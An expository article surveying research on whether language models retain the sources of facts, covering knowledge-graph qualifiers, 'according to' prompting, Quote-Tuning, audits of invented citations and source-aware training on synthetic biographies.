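# Source and Provenance as Qualifiers in Language Model Knowledge

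## What it means for a fact to carry its source

A large language model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, and in doing so it picks up claims about the world. Many of those claims come with a source. A reporter attributes a figure to a ministry, a historian attributes a theory to Ptolemy, and every document in the training data has an author and a publisher. If a trained model keeps a claim but loses its source, readers have a hard time checking the answer. Researchers have taken several approaches to the question of whether models keep sources, and they do not always mean the same thing by it. The precise vocabulary for this question comes from knowledge graphs, whose designers have long had to decide where in a database to record the source of a claim.

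### Triples and qualifiers

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, written (s, r, o), as in (Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich). Triples are easy to store and search, but they lose information. *What a Publication Tells You* (Kroll, Plötzky and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from DBpedia, a public knowledge graph. DBpedia had triples for Barack Obama's posts as senator and as president, and two more for his predecessors, Peter Fitzgerald and George W. Bush, but nothing linked each predecessor to an office. Anyone who searched for President Obama's predecessor got both names.

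The usual remedy is the qualifier, an extra key and value attached to a triple that limits or explains it. Xiong, Nayyeri and colleagues (2023), in *Shrinking Embeddings for Hyper-Relational Knowledge Graphs*, define a hyper-relational fact as a triple together with its set of qualifiers:

((s, r, o), Q), where Q = {(k₁: v₁), …, (kₘ: vₘ)}

When Q is empty, this is an ordinary triple. In their example, Q for Einstein at the University of Zurich is {(major: physics), (degree: PhD)}, which separates that degree from his earlier one at ETH Zurich. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, counted about 1.6 billion statements in the January 2025 edition of Wikidata, a knowledge graph that volunteers and their bots maintain. About a fifth of those statements had at least one qualifier.

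On the face of it a source fits this form perfectly well: ((Sun, orbits, Earth), {(according to: Ptolemy)}).

A language model has no such slots. Its knowledge about Einstein is spread across billions of numerical weights, and nobody can look up Q in them. This is called parametric knowledge, meaning what a model can state from its trained weights without a supporting text in the prompt. Triples are still a handy notation for this knowledge, and researchers who edit single facts in a model write the new fact as a triple. But a model that correctly completes "Einstein studied at" need not contain anything structured like a triple, let alone one with a labelled space for its source.

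### Origin and asserter

The word "source" can mean either the origin of a claim or its asserter. The origin is the document or body of text from which a model learned the claim. The asserter is the person, publication or institution that a text presents as making the claim.

People who build databases worry mostly about origin. *Machine Knowledge* (Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues, 2021), a long survey of how to construct knowledge bases, recommends that every statement carry the page it came from, the time of acquisition and the extraction method. It gives the example of Bob Dylan's Nobel Prize in Literature, tagged with a page on the Nobel Prize's website and the name of the program that extracted the statement. These tags are meant for maintenance, so that a curator can trace a wrong statement to a bad page or a bad program. For a language model, the counterpart of that page is a training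 document.

An asserter, by contrast, appears in the wording of the claim. Vitali and Pasqual (2026), in *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs*, give the example of the *Salvator Mundi*, which according to Martin Kemp is a work by Leonardo da Vinci. There are at least six other theories about who painted it, some of which favour Leonardo's pupils. Naming Kemp therefore shows that this is one position in a dispute.

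Origin and asserter can be the same, as when a model learns Kemp's view from Kemp's own book, but they often differ. If a school textbook contains the line "According to Ptolemy, the Sun orbits the Earth", the textbook is the origin and Ptolemy is the asserter, and the model may never have been trained on Ptolemy's own writing. A model could also learn the asserter more easily than the origin, because the asserter's name is part of the sentence the model learns to predict. The origin is usually missing from the sentence and sometimes from the whole document. Unless somebody adds a label, the model could only infer the origin from style and subject matter.

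### How Wikidata records a source

Besides qualifiers, a Wikidata statement can carry references to the material that supports it. According to Wikidata's *Help:Sources*, a reference has its own property and value, typically "stated in" (P248) for a publication or "reference URL" (P854) for a website or online database. The 2021 wording of Wikidata's verifiability policy describes the site as a "secondary knowledge base", where editors record what the population of Germany is according to a source such as *The World Factbook*, not what it is. Read literally, the policy makes every statement on the site an attributed claim.

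Wikidata's software separates facts from recorded claims more strictly than its policy does. As *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* explains, a Wikidata statement does not by itself assert its content. The software adds a second, plain triple only when the claim counts as a fact, which depends on the statement's rank. A preferred statement always gets the plain triple, a normal one gets it only if there is no preferred alternative, and a deprecated one never does. For the painting *Madonna with the Blue Diadem*, Wikidata holds both the retracted attribution to Raphael and the current one to Gianfrancesco Penni, but only the attribution to Penni has the plain triple.

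References record most provenance, but a few qualifiers record it too. Falquet and Aljalbout sorted the 300 most important qualifiers by what they do. "Statement supported by" (P3680) gives the source of a value, such as the 2018 census for an income figure for Albany, New Zealand. "Determination method or standard" (P459) names the procedure behind a value. Falquet and Aljalbout class both as additional information, which a reader can ignore without changing what the statement means. They class "sourcing circumstances" (P1480) and "nature of statement" (P5102) as epistemic qualifiers. These take values such as "hypothesis" or "disputed", and removing them does change the meaning. For example, Wikidata lists Constantine of Preslav as creator of the Cyrillic script with the qualifier "hypothesis", and without it the attribution would be stronger than the editors intended.

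The border between the two groups is not sharp. "Reason for deprecated rank" (P2241) is classed as a harmless provenance qualifier, but editors use it to explain why a statement is wrong. It is harmless only if whoever reads the data also reads the rank.

In January 2022, Kroll and colleagues found the false triple (Barack Obama, born in, Kenya) in Wikidata. Wikidata's editors had attached a qualifier marking it as something mentioned in a conspiracy theory. With that qualifier, the record is accurate and even useful, for example to someone studying the conspiracy theory. A program that collected every statement but skipped the qualifiers would record the wrong birthplace for Obama.

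### The rule about dropping qualifiers

Most qualifiers are safe to drop. If Einstein took a bachelor's degree at ETH Zurich, then Einstein studied at ETH Zurich. Formal work on hyper-relational facts turns this observation into an axiom called monotonicity. Alivanistos, Berrendorf and colleagues (2021), in *Query Embedding on Hyper-relational Knowledge Graphs*, state it, apart from the choice of letters, like this, with G for the knowledge graph:

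((s, r, o), Q) ∈ G and Q′ ⊆ Q ⟹ ((s, r, o), Q′) ∈ G

If the graph contains a fact with some set of qualifiers, it also contains the same fact with any or all of them removed, and so it contains the bare triple.

Adding a qualifier to a query can never add answers. If an answer fits the longer query, the graph contains a matching statement with all of that query's qualifiers. By the axiom, the graph also contains the same statement with only the shorter query's qualifiers, so the answer fits the shorter query too. For example, a query for where Einstein studied returns the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich, and adding (degree: BSc) leaves only ETH Zurich.

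Xiong and colleagues build the rule into the geometry of ShrinkE, their system for predicting missing facts. It represents the possible answers to a query as a box in a high-dimensional space, and each qualifier as an operation that shrinks the box so that the new one lies entirely inside the old one. The same expectation appears in WDQS Tutorial's *Statements with Qualifiers*, a guide to querying Wikidata, which advises that a statement should still provide useful data without its qualifier.

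The fact ((Sun, orbits, Earth), {(according to: Ptolemy)}) is true as a record of what Ptolemy held, but without the qualifier it becomes (Sun, orbits, Earth), which is false. This breaks the axiom, and the theorem about queries fails with it. If a query asks what the Sun orbits, the right answer is the centre of the Milky Way. Adding (according to: Ptolemy) changes the right answer to the Earth, which was not among the answers before. The qualifier has replaced the answer set, and shrinking a box cannot do that because it can only remove answers.

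Other qualifiers, such as dates, strain the rule too, but dates are easier to accommodate than asserters. Weikum and colleagues give Bonn as the capital of Germany from 1949 to 1990, and without the dates the triple looks false today. If the bare triple means that Bonn was the capital at some time, the rule holds again. The same repair for Ptolemy would make the bare triple mean that somebody holds that the Sun orbits the Earth. That is true, so the rule survives, but the triple is now about someone's belief rather than the Sun.

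Specialists know about the problem and have often avoided it. Xiong and colleagues note in a footnote that some qualifiers create "semantically opaque contexts", and they exclude such cases from their system. In their example, (Crimea, belongs to, Russia) with the qualifier (said by: Putin) does not imply the triple. Alivanistos and colleagues rule out qualifiers that negate a fact, because the axiom would also add the denied fact to the graph.

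Some qualifiers remain in a dataset even when its users assume they have been excluded. The dataset that Alivanistos and colleagues built from Wikidata still contains "reason for deprecated rank", the qualifier that explains why editors consider a statement wrong. In two of their seven query types, including that qualifier made a standard score for ranking answers about 8 percent worse. The variation between runs was almost as large as the effect, so this is only weak evidence that the qualifier confused the model.

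*eSPARQL* (2024) proposes a query language for attributed claims. It traces the difficulty of representing such claims to RDF, the standard format for triples on the web, which treats every triple as either true or unknown and has no way to mark one as false or contested. A record that Christians believe Jesus to be fully divine entails neither that he is nor that he is not. The language lets a user ask for, say, all full deities according to Christianity, and works with triples marked as true, false, unknown or conflicting from that point of view.

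Vitali and Pasqual point out that in a sentence of the form "according to X, φ", the truth of the attribution and the truth of φ are independent, and all four combinations occur. Both are true in "according to Giorgio Vasari, Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*". In "according to Archbishop Ussher, the Earth was created in 4004 BC", the attribution is true but the claim is false. In "according to Vasari, Picasso painted *Guernica*", the claim is true but the attribution is impossible, since Vasari died in 1574. Both are false in "according to Einstein, the Earth was created in 4004 BC".

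On their account, whether the source may be dropped depends on the verb. They write □φ for "the agent holds φ" and borrow axiom T, □φ → φ, from modal logic, the branch of logic that deals with operators such as "necessarily" and "knows". The axiom permits dropping the source, and it holds for knowledge but not for belief. If Alice knows that Moby Dick is a whale, then Moby Dick is a whale, but if Bruce believes that whales are fish, nothing follows about whales. In their software, a curator labels each attributing verb or each body of claims, and only content labelled as knowledge is added to the shared set of facts. A quoted triple without a label is kept separate by default. "According to" is neutral between knowing and believing, so "according to Ptolemy" alone never justifies treating a claim as fact.

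Opaque contexts block a second kind of inference, replacing one term with another that refers to the same thing. Lois Lane thinks that Superman can fly, and Superman is Clark Kent, but it does not follow that Lois thinks Clark Kent can fly. Likewise, we cannot replace "the Sun" in "According to Ptolemy, the Sun orbits the Earth" with "the star at the centre of the Solar System", because Ptolemy would have rejected that description.

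### Four things that "the model encodes the source" could mean

A language model can be tested on whether a source made a claim and on whether the claim is true. Asking the model what Ptolemy taught tests the first, and asking it what the Sun orbits tests the second. A model that answers "the Earth" to the second question because its training data included many texts about Ptolemy has, in effect, dropped the qualifier "according to Ptolemy". "The model encodes the source" can mean at least four things, each with its own test.

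1. Naming a source changes the answer. The model gives one answer to a bare question, meaning a question that names no source, and another when the question begins "According to Ptolemy". In symbols, p(o | s, r) differs from p(o | s, r, a), where p is the probability that the model gives to the object o, and a is the asserter.
2. The model can name the source of its own answer. Having stated a claim, it can produce from its weights the document it learned the claim from, or the person who made it.
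3. The source changes how much the model learns from a claim. Comparable claims from two sources go into training, and later bare questions show that the model internalized one set more than the other. To internalize a text is to treat its content as true when answering later questions.
4. Internal activations differ by source. Activations are the numbers that a model computes on the way to its output. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a property from those numbers, can tell where the model learned a claim even though the prompt names no source. The last condition is needed because a prompt with the word "Ptolemy" in it will produce different activations from one without it, and that is of no interest.

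Each of these can hold without the others. A model can use word association alone to answer "the Earth" whenever Ptolemy's name appears next to a question about the Sun. It may have learned equally well from every book that mentioned Ptolemy, and its weights may hold no trace of which books those were. It may also get the question wrong when the prompt names no source, answering "the Earth" by default and changing its answer only when the prompt names a modern astronomer.

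A model could name a source for a fact even if that source has no other effect. For example, reliable sources agree that Dylan won the Nobel Prize, so putting one of their names in front of a question about it changes nothing, and the model may have learned the fact equally well from all of them. Asked where the fact comes from, the model may still name the Nobel Prize's website. The source also doesn't have to be readable in the activations when the question doesn't mention sources, since the model might retrieve it only on request. However, a model that was never trained on the website's page could still guess it correctly, because it is the obvious place to find such a fact.

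A source can affect how a model learns a claim without the model retaining where the claim came from. Suppose a model discounts claims from a gossip site during training. Afterwards it holds those claims weakly, cannot identify their source, and gives the same answers whether or not a question mentions the site. Weakly held claims probably produce different activations from firmly held ones, so a probe could distinguish the gossip by the model's confidence alone and appear to have detected its source. To rule that out, an experimenter has to compare claims from different sources that the model holds equally firmly. The probe might then find no difference, even though the source did affect learning.

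A probe can also detect a claim's source when no behavioural test can. For example, a publisher's house style might leave a detectable trace in the activations for every claim the model learned from its articles. If no later computation uses that trace, it won't change the model's answers or help the model name the publisher.

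## Prompts that name a source or ask for one

The easiest way to look for sources in a language model is to change the prompt and leave the weights alone. A researcher can name a source in the question and see whether the answer changes, or ask the model where its answer comes from. Both tests need only ordinary access to the model, so researchers ran them early and have run them on dozens of models, but it is easy to read too much into the results.

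### "According to" prompting

Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) at Johns Hopkins University first proposed the idea in *According to*. They took it from journalism, where reporters write "according to" to tie a claim to whoever made it, and asked whether the same words would steer a language model towards text it had memorised from a trustworthy source. After an ordinary question, the researcher adds a one-sentence instruction such as "Answer according to Wikipedia." The model receives no documents and cannot search, so anything it quotes has to come from its weights.

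A prompt that asks for information from Wikipedia names where the text came from, not who made the claims in it. Wikipedia's articles seldom mention Wikipedia by name, so a model would need some record of which claims it learned there to follow the instruction fully.

To measure how far models comply, Weller and colleagues count copied text. Their QUIP-Score, short for Quoted Information Precision, is the share of an answer's 25-character sequences that appear anywhere in a chosen corpus. Twenty-five characters come to about five English words. For an answer Y and a corpus C:

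QUIP(Y; C) = (25-character sequences in Y that occur in C) / (all 25-character sequences in Y)

The 25-character sequences overlap, each starting one character after the last, so a 60-character answer has 60 − 25 + 1 = 36 of them. If 40 characters in a row match a Wikipedia article exactly and nothing else in the answer does, those 40 characters contain 40 − 25 + 1 = 16 matching sequences, and the score is 16/36, or 0.44. Published scores are usually multiplied by 100.

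Wikipedia is too large for the usual tools that compare texts this way. Weller and colleagues estimate that one such tool would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, so they use a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that records whether a string is in the corpus but not where. When they scored whole documents as a check, Wikipedia articles scored 99.9 and random documents from the Pile, a public collection of training text, scored 17.0, so quite a lot of ordinary prose matches Wikipedia for five words at a time.

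The main experiment used ChatGPT. Many of the questions have answers only a few words long, so the researchers also asked for an explanation and scored the explanation. The table gives results for Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. Accuracy is the share of exact matches on Natural Questions and a measure of word overlap with the right answer on HotpotQA.

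| Added after the question | Natural Questions, QUIP-Score | Natural Questions, accuracy | HotpotQA, QUIP-Score | HotpotQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.8 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 35.7 |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3 | 34.8 | 29.2 | 36.6 |
| Use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0 | 33.9 | 30.4 | 36.2 |
| A statement that a direct quote from Wikipedia follows | 33.8 | 27.6 | 28.1 | 33.1 |
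| Use information from Reddit | 26.5 | 31.6 | 22.4 | 35.0 |
| Use no information from Wikipedia | 32.0 | 32.0 | 26.8 | 32.9 |

The best Wikipedia prompt raised the quoting score on Natural Questions from 32.8 to 37.0, and naming Reddit lowered it to 26.5. The prompt that most improved quoting raised accuracy by one point on Natural Questions and lowered it by about one on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. The prompt that announced a direct quote lowered accuracy by five points on Natural Questions and nearly eight on TriviaQA. Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, benefited more from the method, and its accuracy on Natural Questions rose by about a fifth in relative terms.

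The effect also occurs with sources other than Wikipedia. On a set of tax cases, naming the US tax code raised the score measured against the code from 4.4 to 13.3, while accuracy rose from 52 to 55 percent. Naming PubMed, the index of medical papers, added 0.8 to 5.5 points on three sets of medical questions.

Small models gained nothing from the prompt, and OpenAI's smaller ones scored lower with it than without. The benefit grew with model size. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, also mattered. The prompt barely changed the score of an 11-billion-parameter T5 model without this tuning, but it roughly doubled the score of FLAN-T5, the instruction-tuned version. ChatGPT also quoted more when the people or things in a question and its answer occurred together more often in pretraining text, and this relationship was stronger when the prompt named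 Wikipedia.

### What a higher score shows

Weller and colleagues seem right to conclude that prompts can make a model quote more, or less, from a given body of text. This doesn't show that the model has any record of which facts came from Wikipedia, because QUIP-Score measures exact wording, which doesn't always show where a fact came from.

A model that recalls a fact from a Wikipedia article but puts it in fresh words gets no credit for it, while a model that imitates the encyclopedia's style can raise its score with phrases that thousands of articles share. The phrase "was an American politician" is 26 characters long, so it supplies two matching sequences whoever the politician is. Statutes are even more formulaic. "For purposes of this section" has 28 characters and supplies four, and a handful of such phrases could raise a score well above 4.4 without the model recalling a single provision.

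The contrary prompts fit the imitation explanation fairly well. Naming Reddit lowered the score on Natural Questions by six points, as one would expect from a switch to a chattier register. Telling ChatGPT to use nothing from Wikipedia lowered it by less than one point, although a model with a usable record of what it had learned from Wikipedia could have withheld those claims. This evidence isn't decisive, because most of the claims also appear elsewhere and the model may have handled the word "without" badly.

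The popularity effect better supports Weller and colleagues' account. The prompt helped more with well-known subjects, which suggests that ChatGPT was recalling particular passages. If it were only imitating Wikipedia, the prompt should have helped about equally with an obscure village and a famous film, because stock phrases are as available for one as for the other. But the link between a passage and the name "Wikipedia" need not come from a record of origin. Many websites copy Wikipedia articles and credit them, and a model could learn the link from the credit line.

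Quoting does not make an answer true either. Weller and colleagues checked 200 answers by hand, 50 from each quarter of the scale. They found false content in 20 and 22 percent of answers in the two lower quarters, 12 percent in the third and 6 percent in the top one. One of their examples is a false answer that is well grounded, which means only that its words occur in the corpus. The question asks what only you can do, according to Smokey Bear, the mascot of an American campaign against forest fires. The correct answer is to prevent forest fires. GPT-J, a small open model, answered "Only you can see me" without the added prompt and "Only you can remember" with it. The second answer came with an explanation about human memory, which shared more text with Wikipedia. Asking for Wikipedia's words did not lead the model to Smokey's slogan, even though the question already names him as the speaker.

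A better test would compare claims that appear only in Wikipedia with similar claims that appear only elsewhere. If naming Wikipedia helped a model recall the first group but made it worse at recalling the second, style could not explain the result. Weller and colleagues didn't separate claims in this way, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of their experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. A repeat on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, found only a small effect. The best Wikipedia prompt raised the model's score on Natural Questions from 34.9 to 36.2 and made its answers about 12 percent longer.

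### Quote-Tuning

Those Llama figures come from Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), who used them in *Verifiable by Design* as a baseline for a stronger method, Quote-Tuning, which trains a model directly for a higher QUIP-Score. The model writes several answers to each of 20,000 questions, and a program scores them against Wikipedia, so no human labeling is needed. For each question, the program looks for two answers of nearly equal length, one of which quotes clearly more than the other. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, then makes the model more likely to write like the higher-scoring one.

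After tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat's score rose from 34.9 to 54.5 on Natural Questions and from 26.8 to 41.4 on questions from a Reddit forum that was not used in training. Three other open models gained between 10 and 15 points. Before tuning, the Llama model named LeBron James as the player with the most NBA MVP awards and scored 3.9. Afterwards it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, "who has won the award a record six times", and scored 60.6.

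The tuned model was also somewhat more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose from 46.6 to 51.5. It gave slightly fewer informative answers and lost less than two points on each of four general benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to Wikipedia's reliability. If they are right, the same training on a worse corpus should make a model less truthful, and they warn that the choice of corpus matters.

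I would not read Quote-Tuning as teaching the model new facts about its sources, and one of the baselines shows why.

Zhang and colleagues drew 32 answers per question from the untuned model and kept whichever scored highest. This selection alone reached 50.4. The untuned model could already produce the Wikipedia wording, and training mostly made it do so regularly.

The reward doesn't depend on attribution either. The tuned model need not mention Wikipedia or the article, so a reader who wants the article has to search for the quoted words. The score also treats many short matches like a few long ones, though a long quotation is far easier to trace. *ParaPO* (2025) instead trains models to reproduce less of their training text. Developers can evidently increase or decrease quoting whether or not the model has kept information about where the words came from.

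### Asking for the source

Most people who want a source ask the model for one. Without a search engine, the model has to produce an intrinsic citation, one that comes from its weights. Some researchers train models to do this, but ordinary chatbots have not been trained for it, and in 2023 they became notorious for citing sources that did not exist. That year, a US judge sanctioned two New York lawyers over a brief that contained fictitious cases from ChatGPT.

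Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, proposed invented references as a test case for studying false output because they are common and easy to check. The researchers picked 200 topics in computer science, asked each model for five existing titles per topic, and searched the web for each title in quotation marks. GPT-4 invented 46.8 percent of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6 percent and the largest Llama 2 model 66.2 percent. Many of the invented titles combined parts of real ones.

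They then tested two ways for a model to detect papers it had invented. In the first, they asked the model directly, several times, whether the paper exists. In the second, based on police interviews, they asked in separate sessions who wrote the paper and compared the answers, expecting them to agree for real papers and differ for invented ones. With GPT-4, both methods scored about 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The interview method fails when a title suggests an author. GPT-4 invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and credited it all three times to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*.

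Agrawal and colleagues infer that models invent references partly because of how they generate text, since the weights hold enough information to flag many of the invented ones. For real papers, the models often gave the right authors consistently, so the weights hold bibliographic facts. But this doesn't show that the weights connect any claim to the paper it came from.

Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*, came closer to testing that connection by asking ChatGPT 160 questions about farming and requesting evidence with each answer. About half of the answers were at least partly correct, but 385 of the 450 references (86 percent) did not exist. The invented references looked plausible because they often named real journals and real researchers, and their volume and issue numbers matched the year. Some of the researchers were prominent in medicine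 rather than agriculture.

Even the references that existed are poor evidence of memory for sources. About 85 percent were Wikipedia pages, and the title of a Wikipedia page is easy to guess from its topic (the page about barley is titled "Barley").

### Rates on newer models

Newer models invent fewer references, but they still invent many when they answer without search. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 passages from published papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it. For the five models first released in 2026, 35.3 percent of responses named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes, and 31.8 percent named a real paper with the correct journal, year and authors. Most of the rest had some error in the details.

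Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention, 10.2 percent, but it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, 21.3 percent of its responses were inventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, had a rate of 13.0 percent. It named a real, identifiable paper in 76.6 percent of its responses, but gave the right authors for only 28.7 percent of those papers. Across the models, the usual mistake was to give the correct first author followed by made-up coauthors.

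This test is a limited measure of memory. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was a fabrication that had been published, so there was no true reference to recover. They also did not check whether the papers that models named support the passages. The results measure how often a model can name some real paper on demand, which is easier than naming the one a claim came from.

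Other audits found a similar spread. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models, many of them small, and found rates of invented citations from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, tested 13 models on 40 areas of computer science and found rates from 14 to 95 percent, with GPT-5 at 51 percent. They pooled runs with and without online search, and search made no consistent difference. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) also finds that models still invent citations when they can search the web.

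The one contrary report is a Russian news item, Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, which describes a Stanford study in which the newest models hardly ever invented references. Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Topaz and colleagues demanded a complete reference for a passage that often had no genuine one, which is much harder to provide than well-known work on a broad topic.

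Invented citations reach the scientific record. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone.

Naser also put the same questions to the models without asking for references, a control that earlier audits lacked. His software found no citations in the 3,030 responses. It looked for formal features such as a journal name or a digital identifier, so it would not have counted a phrase like "according to the World Health Organization." If these models contain information about the documents behind their answers, the questions alone did not elicit it as formal citations.

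### Fame and age

How often models invent references depends partly on publication dates. All ten of Naser's models invented a larger share of references when he asked for "recent" works than when he asked for "seminal" ones, by 12 to 24 percentage points. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the invented share rose from 28 percent of references dated 2000 to 99 percent of those dated 2025. Part of that rise is unavoidable, since a model cannot know papers that appeared after its training data ends. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports that the share of Claude Sonnet's citations that demonstrably existed fell from 38 to 12 percent when the prompt restricted publication dates.

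Models recall famous papers more readily. The titles that recurred in the runs by Xu and colleagues were landmarks such as "U-Net", a standard method in image analysis. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a 2024 study in which Algaba and colleagues asked three models to fill in missing citations from 166 machine-learning papers. About two thirds of the suggestions were real papers, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the papers originally cited.

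A model's ability to cite papers seems to reflect knowledge of how people cite. The model tends to reproduce a title accurately if thousands of bibliographies repeat it, but produces a plausible mixture if the title appeared only once in its training data. It could learn this entirely from reference lists, without training on the text of the papers it cites.

Repetition is a fairly good sign that a reference is real, as Agrawal and colleagues would predict. Naser found that 88.9 percent of the citations a model produced in at least two runs existed, as did 95.6 percent of those that three or more models agreed on. Asking a model whether a reference is real works less well. Xu and colleagues gave their models 100 references from published papers, half of them invalid, and the models classified only 38 percent correctly. Random guessing would get about half right, so something in the test itself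 may partly explain the low score. The task also differed from the one that GPT-4 handled well in 2023, because the invalid references came from other people's papers rather than from the model being tested.

Models' knowledge of web addresses is similarly sound in general but unreliable in detail. *FrontierFinance* (2026) tracked AI agents as they researched financial questions with a search tool. In 26.7 percent of its page requests, Claude Fable 5 skipped the search and went to a site it had not yet come across in the task, typically a standard one such as the US securities regulator's. Those requests failed more often than requests for addresses found by searching, because some of the addresses did not exist and some sites block automated visitors.

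### Naming the paper behind a finding

The most direct evidence on whether a model can connect a claim with its source comes from an appendix to *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of findings from leading economics and finance journals. The main task is to predict the direction of an effect, for example whether a higher subsidy raised insurance take-up in a Chinese province. To test whether models were just recalling the studies, the researchers took 68 findings from different papers and asked 19 models to name the paper. The models were given the setting, the cause and the outcome, but not the result, and they could not search.

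Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct title, the correct journal and at least one correct author for 77.9 percent of the findings, compared with 26.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 7.4 percent for GPT-5.2 and an average of 0.6 percent for seven open-weight models. Guessing cannot produce a rate as high as Gemini's, so at least one recent model can identify a paper from a description of the study it reports.

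Lee and colleagues then tested whether models did better on the findings whose papers they could name, and found no reliable link in any model (correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.14). GPT-5.2 predicted the right direction about 73 percent of the time on the full benchmark, though it could hardly ever name a paper. With 68 findings, the test could easily miss a modest link. A model can often work out the direction from general economics, without remembering any study. As Lee and colleagues point out, a model that fails to name a paper may still have absorbed its result.

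Gemini's success also has more than one explanation. It may have learned a finding from the paper itself, or from a news story, a lecture or one of the many later papers that summarise the result and name the authors in the same sentence. If it learned from one of these secondhand sources, it learned who made the claim from a document other than the original paper. Distinguishing these cases requires a list of Gemini's training documents, which Google does not publish.

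## Training models to cite the document a fact came from

Researchers who train a model themselves know which documents they have added. They can label each document and train the model to give the right label with its answer. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) introduced a method for this, which they call source-aware training, in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. Tests of ordinary chatbots had mostly found invented references, and Khalifa and colleagues asked whether a model could learn to cite sources more accurately.

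### How source-aware training works

The method trains an existing language model in two stages. The researchers first continue pretraining the model on a new collection in which each document has a unique identifier string. They then tune it on questions paired with an answer and the identifier of a supporting document. The tuning questions come from only half of the documents and the test questions come from the other half, so the model must cite documents whose identifiers appeared only in the first stage.

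The pretraining stage keeps the usual objective. Write x for a document, c for its identifier and x̂ for the document with the identifier inserted. Training adjusts the weights θ to maximise the log-probability of all m documents:

Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ log P(x̂⁽ⁱ⁾; θ)

A language model predicts each token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The position of the identifier therefore determines what the model learns to predict it from. Khalifa and colleagues compared four options:

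1. No identifier. This is ordinary pretraining and serves as the baseline.
2. One identifier at the start. The model learns to predict the text from the identifier, but never the identifier from the text.
3. One identifier at the end. The model learns to predict the identifier from the whole document.
4. An identifier after every sentence. The model has to produce the identifier for the first time after a single sentence, and then again after each of the others.

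Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence to keep their processors busy, and the model can use everything earlier in the sequence when it predicts the next token. When it predicts the third document's identifier, for example, it also uses the text of the first two, so it learns to link that identifier with facts from the wrong documents. In early trials, packing badly impaired citation. Khalifa and colleagues therefore switched off attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens, between documents in the same sequence.

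In the tuning stage, each of the l examples consists of a question z, a response r and an identifier c, and training maximises

Σᵢ₌₁ˡ log [P(r⁽ⁱ⁾ | z⁽ⁱ⁾; θ) · P(c⁽ⁱ⁾ | r⁽ⁱ⁾, z⁽ⁱ⁾; θ)]

The model answers first, then predicts the document's identifier from the question and its own answer. This causes a problem when a single identifier is placed at the end of each document. The identifier follows a whole document during pretraining, but only a question and one fact at test time.

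One remedy is to have the model recite the rest of the document after its answer, and then give the identifier. For example, when asked where Joslyn Valdez studied, the model answers "Harvard University", continues with the document's next sentence, which is about Ellie Kemp's career at Apple and Oracle, and ends with the identifier. This makes the text before the identifier much more like what the model saw in pretraining, but it also makes the output longer for every question.

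### A test on invented biographies

The test collection, BioCite, has 100,000 short documents about fictional people. Each document mixes facts about two to four people, such as "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams", and each fact occurs in only one document. Each document's identifier joins the first three letters of each person's surname, with the surnames in random order, so a document about people named Austin, Brown, Johnston and Goodwin has the identifier bro-goo-aus-joh.

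Khalifa and colleagues asked TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 20,000 questions about documents that had supplied no tuning examples. Their software let the model output only existing document identifiers, so it could cite the wrong document but not invent one. They scored a citation only when the answer was right.

With an identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8 percent of the questions correctly, and its top citation was right for 47.3 percent of those correct answers. Picking at random from 100,000 documents would almost never give the right citation. A single identifier at the start or the end worked poorly, but with the reciting step, a single identifier at the end was enough for reasonable citation.

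A model might guess an identifier made from a surname, because a question about Adelyn West already suggests one containing "wes". To check for this, Khalifa and colleagues took 352,000 pairs of questions about different people with the same surname and compared the model's top ten identifiers for each question. If the model relied mainly on surnames, the two lists would largely agree, but their average overlap was only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

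A second experiment is more convincing because it used random eight-digit numbers as identifiers, which removed the clue. The top citation was still right for 39.8 percent of correctly answered questions. The difference between the two designs may be smaller than it looks, because the model with numeric identifiers answered more questions correctly, 95.9 percent. It gave both a right answer and a right citation for about 38 percent of all questions, compared with 42 percent for the surname design.

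The results above come from training on three versions of each document, each with its sentences in a different order. Without these shuffled copies, the model did much worse at citing. Khalifa and colleagues also tried copying the facts into other, randomly chosen documents, which improved the model's answers but not its citations.

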